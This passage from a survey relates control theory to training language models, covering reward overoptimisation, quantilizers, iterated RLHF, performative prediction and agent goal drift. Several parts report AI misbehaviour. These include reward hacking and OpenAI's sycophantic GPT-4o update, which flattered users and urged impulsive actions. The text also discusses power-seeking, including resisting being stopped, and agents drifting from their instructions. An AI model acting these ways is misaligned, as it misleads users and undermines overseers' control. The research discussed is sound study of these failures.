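A fixed penalty cannot wind up because it accumulates nothing. Dai and colleagues proposed one that applies only where the reward model lacks evidence. They train a second model to predict the text in the reward model's training data. If this second model gives a token (a word or part of a word) a probability below 0.0001, their algorithm assigns the token a fixed value of −15, which is lower than any normal value. Other tokens keep their normal values. In one set of runs, the reward model was less reliable on answers with such low-probability tokens, matching the gold model's choice in 58% of comparisons between them and 76% of comparisons between answers without them.

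With GPT-4o as judge, the final policy's answers beat the original model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO. Results were similar for penalties between −10 and −25, so the method does not need a controller to find the right value. The method still needs a good model of the training data, and improvement was slower with a threshold of 0.001 or 0.0000001.

### Holding entropy at a setpoint

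*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies proportional-integral control to the entropy of the policy's choice of each token. Training on mathematics problems tends to lower entropy until the model keeps producing the same kinds of answer and stops finding better ones. But too much entropy makes the output noisy and training unstable.

Yang and colleagues, at Tencent, proved that under simple conditions training only on better-than-average answers lowers entropy, and training only on worse-than-average answers raises it. Their controller therefore gives the better answers a weight of 1 + α and the worse ones 1 − α, with

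α = K_P × (current entropy − target) + K_I × (sum of past differences).

The target is 0.1, K_P is 1 and K_I is 0.01. If entropy has stayed at 0.05 for 100 updates, the proportional and integral terms each contribute −0.05, so α is −0.1. The better answers then have a weight of 0.9 and the worse ones 1.1, which pushes entropy up. In practice, the controller only changes the weights of tokens that the policy gives a probability above 95%. These tokens affected entropy more in a test, and leaving the rare tokens alone disturbs training less.

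Yang and colleagues prove that the proportional term alone brings entropy to its target when each update uses fresh answers from the current policy (*on-policy* training), but that a steady error remains without the integral term when updates use answers from an older version of the policy (*off-policy* training). The error probably remains for the same reason as in the heated room. Answers from an older policy exert a lasting push on entropy, and only the integral term's stored sum can keep opposing that push after the error has gone. In the off-policy experiment, entropy stayed near the target only with both terms.

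The main tests started from Qwen3-8B-Base after some supervised training in mathematics. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. NSR and AEC are two other methods of managing entropy. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
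| Before reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy: GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy: NSR | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| On-policy: AEC | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy: EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy: GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy: EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy: EntroPIC, both terms | 54.7% | 73.2% |

Under plain GRPO, entropy fell sharply after 1,000 on-policy steps, and performance then declined. With NSR, Clip_cov and KL_cov, entropy rose out of control. AEC kept it above the target, and only EntroPIC held it at the target. The off-policy results are the best evidence for the integral term, because adding it raised average accuracy by 2.5 points with the rest of the method unchanged.

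Yang and colleagues also used EntroPIC to train OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the result with QuestA and JustRL, two models trained from the same starting point. EntroPIC averaged 65.4% over nine benchmarks, against 63.7% for QuestA and 62.1% for JustRL. Much of the lead over QuestA comes from the Minerva benchmark, where EntroPIC scored 36.4% and QuestA 25.3%. Without Minerva, that lead shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.5.

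A developer still has to choose the target entropy by hand, and Yang and colleagues expect little benefit where entropy is already stable. The formula for α also doesn't limit the accumulated error. With an unreachable target and a constant error of 0.05, the integral term would take 2,000 updates to reach 1, where one group of answers loses all its weight. Because the gain is low, both windup and recovery would be slow.

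### PID control across a model's layers

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining, by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) treat the network's layers as successive moments in time. The error at each layer is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. They show that several existing methods amount to proportional control and leave a steady error.

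In tests on a randomly initialised network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error under proportional control levelled off above zero. Adding an integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, which a derivative term reduced. The feedback operates only while researchers compute the steering vectors from example prompts. When the model later answers a new prompt, the steering is open-loop, because the model uses the stored vectors and no measurement of its answer corrects them.

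### Is overoptimisation a form of windup?

Overoptimisation itself can be compared, more loosely, to windup, since the policy keeps accumulating updates after they stop helping and then overshoots. None of the papers above tests this idea, so it is an inference from the three conditions for windup: accumulated error, a limit on its effect, and accumulation past that limit.

A policy's weights accumulate past updates, but those updates follow the gradient of a reward that has no setpoint, so no error changes sign when the policy has gone far enough. There is also no limit beyond which updates stop changing the outputs. Updates were still changing them in Gao and colleagues' runs, where the KL divergence and the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell.

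Best-of-n sampling is the strongest counterexample. It changes no weights and carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, yet its gold reward also rises and then falls. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without an integrator, and anti-windup methods would not fix it. A better comparison is a heating loop with integral action and a faulty thermometer, where the controller works properly but brings the room to the wrong temperature.

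Something closer to windup can appear later if developers correct the reward model and continue training the same policy. In the two-answer example, the more extreme the policy's odds have become, the more slowly further training changes them. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the corrected reward model scores B one point higher than A. A policy at 9 to 1 in favour of A takes 13 units of training time to return to even odds, while one at 1,000 to 1 takes 1,014. Developers who expect to correct the reward model therefore have another reason to stop training early or keep a KL penalty.

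## Aiming at a target instead of a maximum, 2016 to 2026

Stopping training early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. A thermostat avoids this problem because its setpoint defines what temperature is high enough. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving AI systems targets instead of quantities to maximise, and a few have tried this with learned rewards.

### Satisficing and quantilizers

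To *satisfice* is to choose an action whose expected utility reaches some minimum, without looking for the best one. Suppose a factory's planning program can choose among 1,000 production plans, and a human manager would be equally likely to pick any of them. The program estimates each plan's profit and gives its highest estimate, £1 million, to a plan that ignores sales and would lose £5 million.

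A maximiser picks this plan every time. A satisficer with a threshold of £200,000 accepts any plan with an estimate above that. If 200 plans qualify and it chooses among them at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the ruinous one. But the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how it chooses, and with a threshold of £900,000 the ruinous plan might be the only one that qualifies.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more exact rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. This distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each one. With q = 0.1, the factory's program picks one of the 100 highest-ranked plans. It then has a 1 in 100 chance of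 picking the ruinous plan, so the expected loss from that plan is £50,000, compared with £5,000 for the human manager. With q = 0.01, the expected loss is £500,000.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. Taylor proved that if costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of following γ. Among strategies that guarantee this bound, quantilization is optimal.

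The guarantee is stronger than a limit on KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from γ, and gives a one-in-a-million action a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could give that action a probability of about 20%, because KL divergence limits only an average. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward from best-of-n sampling still fell at large n, so such a guarantee limits the damage but does not prevent overoptimisation.

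*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. This works only if the heap is mostly good, and the paper also raises the question of where such trusted distributions come from. Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the bound compounds. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a rare action 10 times as likely, so it can make an accident that requires that action three times in a row 1,000 times as likely.

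A discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. A developer can approximate one without training by drawing 100 answers from a reference model and choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring ones.

### Proxy points in a dialogue model

In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues directly tested targets on learned rewards. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of human conversation transcripts. The model read a snippet of conversation and wrote the next utterance, which was scored against what the person had said using two component rewards. METEOR measured how well the wording matched, including synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier put both utterances in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

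Their stand-in for true quality was the average of three measures of overlap with the real utterance and three measures of diversity. They chose these measures so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore compare remedies for overoptimisation, but it can't show how often overoptimisation occurs or whether people would prefer the results.

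When they trained the policy on one reward alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward level at the peak a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards may be correlated, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a METEOR reward of 0.23 and an intent reward of 0.48, and these values worked better as targets than the proxy points they had found separately.

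They then compared five objectives, with five runs of each.

| Method | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise both rewards, with fixed weights and a KL penalty | Worse than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from both targets, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best methods |
| All-PPO | Maximise both rewards, but keep each at or below its target | Stayed below the targets; training was unstable |
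| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward at or above its target | Second best; intent rose past its target |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward at its target | Best by a small margin |

ξ-PPO is a true regulator. Its multipliers can become negative, so if the intent score stays above 0.48, a higher score eventually counts against the policy. (These are the multipliers that sometimes responded too slowly.) PPO-SAT also aimed at target values and did worse, so the targets alone don't explain the improvement. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that it helps to adjust the weights and the policy together. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when they trained both for three times as long.

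When the targets were 10% too low, performance rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, the policy neglected the KL term and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful.

The high targets may have failed for the same reason as the heated room with a setpoint of 2. A regulator that can't reach its setpoint keeps pushing in the same direction, so in effect it becomes a maximiser. In the runs trained on intent alone, the plotted scores are roughly between 0.44 and 0.50, so a target of 0.53 may have been out of reach.

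Finding the right targets took ten preliminary runs. A version that needed less training searched for them within a single run twice the usual length. It trained the policy to reach a pair of targets, measured the evaluation score, and used the result to choose the next pair. The researchers limited each attempt to an eighth of the training steps so that unreachable targets wouldn't use up the run. The search performed well, although it sometimes settled on a pair that was only locally best. The range of workable targets was also small, so the first guesses may already have included a good one.

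Every version needed some access to the measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that developers could occasionally freeze training and consult human evaluators. This outer loop would then supply the setpoint, which developers would need to recheck whenever the relationship between proxy and quality changed.

### Rewards that level off

A developer can also reshape the reward so that very high scores earn little extra. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which compares each answer's score r with the score of a reference answer:

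PAR reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the new reward is the predicted chance that a person prefers the policy's answer to the reference. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal and levels off at 1. A lead of five points gives a reward of 0.993, and raising the lead to ten adds less than 0.007.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the results, including scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

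| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Answer length, relative to the start | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits rise and fall with the running mean of the policy's scores, so the policy can always gain by beating its recent average. This probably explains why clipping failed. When Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings on the score, lower ceilings gave better win rates.

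PAR has no setpoint, because a higher score always earns slightly more reward. Its reward ceiling also does little to restrict the best policy under a KL penalty. No two PAR rewards differ by more than 1, so that policy can change the starting model's odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/w), where w is the penalty weight. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, which allows a factor of up to e^200. The theoretical optimum can therefore still be extreme, and PAR must help mainly by changing how training approaches it.

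Their own explanation is that very large rewards make the predictions of the *critic*, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward, unstable, and the policy then takes steps that are too large. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. So some of the benefit may come from steadier training, not only from less exploitation of the reward model's errors.

The results also depended on the model. With Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps of training on the raw score, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. To check the automatic judges, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a run with PAR. They preferred the policy's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the 68.5% from the judge, GPT-5-nano.

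PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was to keep quality near its peak for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The reward also levelled off during this period, and Fu and colleagues suggest using that plateau as a signal to stop. But the plateau is in the reward model's own scores, and a model with different errors might give scores that level off while quality is already falling.

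### Homeostatic and aspiration-based goals

Some researchers want to define a system's goals so that excess counts as a failure. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that AI safety tests neglect basic themes from biology and economics, including *homeostasis*, which means keeping quantities such as body temperature within bounds. Ashby's homeostat was an early machine that did this.

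Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, add that too much of a homeostatic quantity harms the objective the system was pursuing, just as eating far too much defeats the purpose of eating. They also want systems to balance several objectives at once. A penalty on squared deviations achieves this balance. Missing one target by 4 units adds 16 to the penalty, while missing two targets by 2 units each adds 8, so the system reduces the penalty most by correcting its largest deviation.

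For goals with no natural upper limit, such as accumulating money, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns. Each further gain then counts for less, so the system does better by turning to objectives it has neglected.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues develop a related approach in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). An *aspiration* is a target for the expected value of some measure, and the system may have several. Suppose one plan produces 60 bottles on average and another produces 140. To meet an aspiration of 100, the system can choose either plan with equal probability. Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, so the designer can choose among them on other grounds, such as safety.

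### Language models as regulators

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can regulate when asked to. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model received the rules, the full history and its separate rewards, and replied with the amount to consume.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one quantity near a target despite random disturbances. It earned a small reward for consumption but lost 10 points per unit when the quantity was more than 10 units off target. Both models mostly succeeded.

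The next task had two such quantities, both with a target of 100. They were independent, so the model only had to solve the first problem twice. Both models sometimes held one quantity near its target and drove the other far above it. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both correctly for 41 steps, then began overconsuming the second and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units and the quantity was 10,984 above its target, so it received a reward of 325 and a penalty of 109,840.

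The task also made overshoot hard to correct. The model could add to a quantity but not subtract from it, so it had to wait for random changes to bring the level down. In the single-target task, these lowered it by only one unit per step on average. Being unable to subtract made an early overshoot last longer, but it doesn't explain why the model kept adding.

In a third task, the model divided ten units per step between two totals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units added 0.9 points but would have added 6.3 if given to the other total, and it lost another 460 points because of the imbalance. Performance improved in a version of the task with an explicit hint about balance, but some failures remained.

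Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own earlier actions, which would fit the steady increases of 5 units. They also suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or that training that adds rewards together may teach them to neglect some objectives. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The published tables show selected failures without failure rates, and some runs succeeded throughout. Larger and newer models may do better. The experiments test whether models follow a homeostatic instruction, so they leave open how a model trained on homeostatic rewards would behave.

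### The cost of certainty

A target doesn't remove every reason for extreme action. Suppose the factory's owner wants exactly 1,000 bottles in stock, and the program maximises the probability that the stock is 1,000. After counting 1,000 bottles, it may put that probability at 99%. Although the target limits the number of bottles, the program can always raise the probability a little more by counting again, installing cameras, and finally locking the warehouse so that nobody can remove a bottle.

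A squared penalty has the same weakness. The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, so a planner whose average error is zero can still improve its score by reducing the variance. A thermostat does not do this, because it responds only to the measured error and does nothing when that error is zero. The objection therefore applies to systems that plan ahead to optimise a score, even when the score peaks at a target.

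One reply is to accept a range of values, as the *BioBlue* tasks do. A range is easier to be certain of hitting, but a planner may still try to make sure it stays inside the range. Aspirations work better, because a system that only needs to average 1,000 bottles gains nothing from reducing the variance. But a plan with equal chances of 0 and 2,000 bottles also meets that aspiration, so the designer has to exclude such plans separately.

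Pihlakas proposes giving the program several objectives, so that effort spent guarding bottles leaves less for something else. This works if the objectives compete for the same resources and at least one of them covers the harm. If guarding the warehouse takes little effort, the program can do it and still meet its other targets.

### Delegation and power

A satisficer may also build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach its threshold. Designing the system to limit its effort doesn't solve this, because writing and starting another program may take little effort.

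MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid the problem if delegation to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. If a human would delegate once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. But factory managers already use software that optimises schedules and prices. Delegation might be quite likely under a distribution based on their behaviour, and the quantilizer would then offer little protection.

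*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that decision rules tend to seek power if someone can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the utility function. These rules include quantilizers, so the conclusion does not depend on exact maximisation. A system with a modest target may still benefit from keeping its options open or preventing people from stopping it.

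### Faulty measures and missing setpoints

A system can meet a target on a proxy and still produce poor results if the proxy is flawed. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus a bonus for length, and the developer sets a target of 8. An answer with a quality of 6 and a bonus of 2 meets the target, but so does one with a quality of 1 and a bonus of 7. Moskovitz's proxy points worked because, for that model and training method, text with a certain score was usually good. Another method might reach the same score with worse text.

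Less optimisation still helps against some errors. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways pursuing a proxy can fail, and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. Random noise matters even at low levels. Failures at extreme values and deliberate manipulation of the proxy tend to appear at higher levels, so a moderate target may avoid them, but tests at moderate levels may also fail to reveal them.

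Many goals also have no natural setpoint. A developer can specify how warm a room should be, but not the point at which making a proof more correct or a cancer treatment more effective becomes harmful. Diminishing returns reduce the incentive to neglect other goals, but they don't set a stopping point. The discussion in Forethought's newsletter notes that a system with diminishing marginal utility can still maximise expected utility.

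*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, argues that making an agent optimise less strongly would restrict all its planning, good and bad, and significantly reduce its performance, so the added safety would probably not justify the loss. In the experiments with flawed learned rewards, however, the policies that pursued the reward less strongly produced better answers. The plan and the experiments can both be right, because optimising less strongly hurts performance more when the reward is accurate.

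The same plan discusses limiting how far ahead an agent optimises instead of how strongly. During training, the agent receives no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so training does not reinforce longer schemes. The plan cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which agents trained this way, with added feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, avoided reward hacking that takes several steps.

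## Renewing the learned reward during training, 2022 to 2026

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training goes on, whether the policy maximises its learned reward or aims at a target. Developers can close the outer loop by retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic called this *iterated online RLHF* in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained the best policy they could, let the workers talk to it, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy, updating the models roughly once a week for about five weeks.

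They did this because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. In one test, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first reward model. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second scored the policy lower than the first did. The original language model rarely wrote excellent replies, so the comparisons included few examples from which a reward model could learn what makes one excellent reply better than another. An improved policy writes more excellent replies to compare.

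A controlled comparison tested whether fresh data helped. Two policies differed only in the data used to train their reward models. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The second learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally among the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The gain did not come from having more data, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of best-of-n sampling.

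Fresh comparisons are also harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original model, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly policies. Training also makes a policy's replies less varied, so the researchers kept several versions in use at once to maintain variety in the data. Engineers add a probing signal to an adaptive controller for much the same reason.

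### What k rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their overoptimisation law, in which one reward model gives a gain of d(α − β ln d) at distance d, to predict the effect of retraining. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy to distance d. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

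R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. The new peak is where the slope is zero:

α − β ln d − β + β ln k = 0, so d = k × e^(α/β − 1) = kd*,

where d* is the peak for a single round. At that point the bracket in R equals β, so the peak gain is kβd*, or k times the old one. In effect, each round stops exactly at its own peak, and the next reward model makes the same climb possible again. The table gives the predicted gain as a percentage of the single-round peak.

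| Distance, relative to d* | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 169% | 239% |
| 2 | 61% | 200% | 339% |
| 2.72 | 0% | 188% | 377% |
| 4 | −155% | 123% | 400% |

The formula cannot hold for every k. At a fixed distance, it predicts that the gain grows without limit as retraining becomes more frequent, because the original law has an infinite slope at the start of training. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round. Keeping α constant is also optimistic, because it assumes that the hundredth round has as much room for improvement as the first.

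Retraining reduces only the loss from the β term. It leaves α, and therefore the effect of random noise, unchanged, because a new reward model trained in the same way is about as noisy as the last.

Retraining also preserves the labellers' own mistakes. Anthropic's labellers often preferred replies containing broken web links. A reward model trained on their new judgments would keep rewarding such links, however often the researchers retrained it.

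### Four rounds in an experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, standing in for human labellers, compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

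In the most reliable set-ups, each round started from the policy's original weights. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first. Using only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still gave much better results than a single round, so fresher data helped as well as more data.

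For most methods, however, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Gao's formula does not describe these runs, because distances do not add up across rounds when the policy returns to its starting point.

The results were worst when each round instead continued from the last policy, as the formula assumes. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied after long training.

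These runs do not refute the prediction of a k-fold peak, because it requires each round to stop at its own peak. When a round runs past its peak, the next round has a better reward model but starts from a damaged policy. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights. The average score improved steadily, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover.

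### ChatGPT's flattering update

Anthropic's outer loop used feedback from paid workers who were given instructions. ChatGPT's users provide much more feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used these ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the result as a noticeably more sycophantic model, which flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

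The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

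OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the signals' weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the reference policy gives the two replies even odds, the best policy favours the candid reply by about 55 to 1 under the first weights and the flattering reply by about 7 to 1 under the second.

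OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

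The outer loop was closed in this case, because users' ratings shaped the model's reward. But the ratings measured whether a user liked a reply at that moment, and OpenAI wanted replies that served users well over time. More ratings would only have measured momentary approval more precisely. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was not an independent check.

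In its account, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included fresher data and better use of memory of past conversations. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good.

### When a model changes its judges

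OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A deployed model can change what its users ask for and what they approve of, and their later ratings then train its successor.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed such loops in general. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the resulting data, the model may reach a *performatively stable* point, where retraining no longer changes it.

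A single number is enough to show when this happens. Let θ be the amount of praise in a chatbot's replies. Suppose users at first want 1 unit, and each unit they receive raises the amount they want by ε. If developers repeatedly retrain the chatbot to match what users currently want, then

next θ = 1 + εθ.

Starting from zero with ε = 0.5, the amount of praise rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. With ε = 0.9, it approaches 10. With ε = 1.1, it rises to 1, 2.1 and 3.31 and grows without limit. The resting value is 1/(1 − ε), which has the same form as Black's amplifier formula, but the feedback here reinforces the input instead of opposing it.

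The general condition for retraining to converge is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope changes when the model or the data change. (This β is unrelated to the one in the overoptimisation law.) For the squared error in the praise example, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge when the condition doesn't hold.

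At the stable point with ε = 0.5, the measured error is zero because users receive exactly the praise they want. But they now want twice as much praise as they did at first, and the error does not measure whether that is good for them.

When predictions push outcomes in the opposite direction, retraining can oscillate. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise fill it. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0% and 100%, and every prediction is wrong. No single prediction is stable in this example, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. Here, an app that alternated between predictions of 50% and 49.9% would produce jams half the time, so both predictions would be close to the average rate of jams.

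The 2026 survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes regularisation that slows retraining and prevents large jumps between rounds. In the one-number example, this stops oscillation but not runaway growth. With ε = −1.5, full retraining produces ever wider swings, while moving halfway each time settles at 0.4. With ε = 1.1, half-steps only reduce the growth rate from 10% to 5% per round. Stopping the growth requires a pull towards a fixed reference (leakage). With a penalty of 0.2θ² added to the squared error, the praise settles at 10.

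A stable model can have a larger error than another model would. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If the chance of the event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the outcome has become more predictable. A developer who trained for the lowest error after deployment would therefore reward influence over people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the model with the largest error of all.

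Wolf and colleagues apply the theory to iterated RLHF, where the reward model is the predictor and the policy trained on it produces the next data. They conclude that the convergence condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. With their KL penalty weight of 0.0001, a score gap of 0.001 in the two-answer example moves the best policy from even odds to about 22,000 to 1. A stronger penalty makes the policy less sensitive, so it may also help repeated retraining converge.

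### Goal drift in agents

A model's outputs can also affect its later behaviour without any retraining. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a long task by calling software tools, and its input at each step includes its own earlier actions. If one of those actions departs from the goal in the original instructions, the model can follow that example and depart from the goal again. Researchers call a gradual departure of this kind *goal drift*.

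Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They instructed an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while giving it emails and news stories that favoured the other goal. An agent that put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

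When the prompt stated the goal plainly, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Adding sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

Drift was harder to prevent when an agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then switch to another, and longer first phases led to more drift. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones that violated the goal.

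Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the text caused the drift. They replaced the whole first phase with one meaningless message of equal length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

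In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these showed no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Every model took over the same run, so the differences between models may partly reflect that run.

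A model that resists drift in one setting may still drift in another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when the surrounding text appealed to a value such as security or privacy. GPT-5 mini, which had kept to its goal in the investment fund, drifted most towards these values. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions and found another kind of drift, in which even frontier models could depart from their usual manner as assistants after a session.

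### Restating the goal

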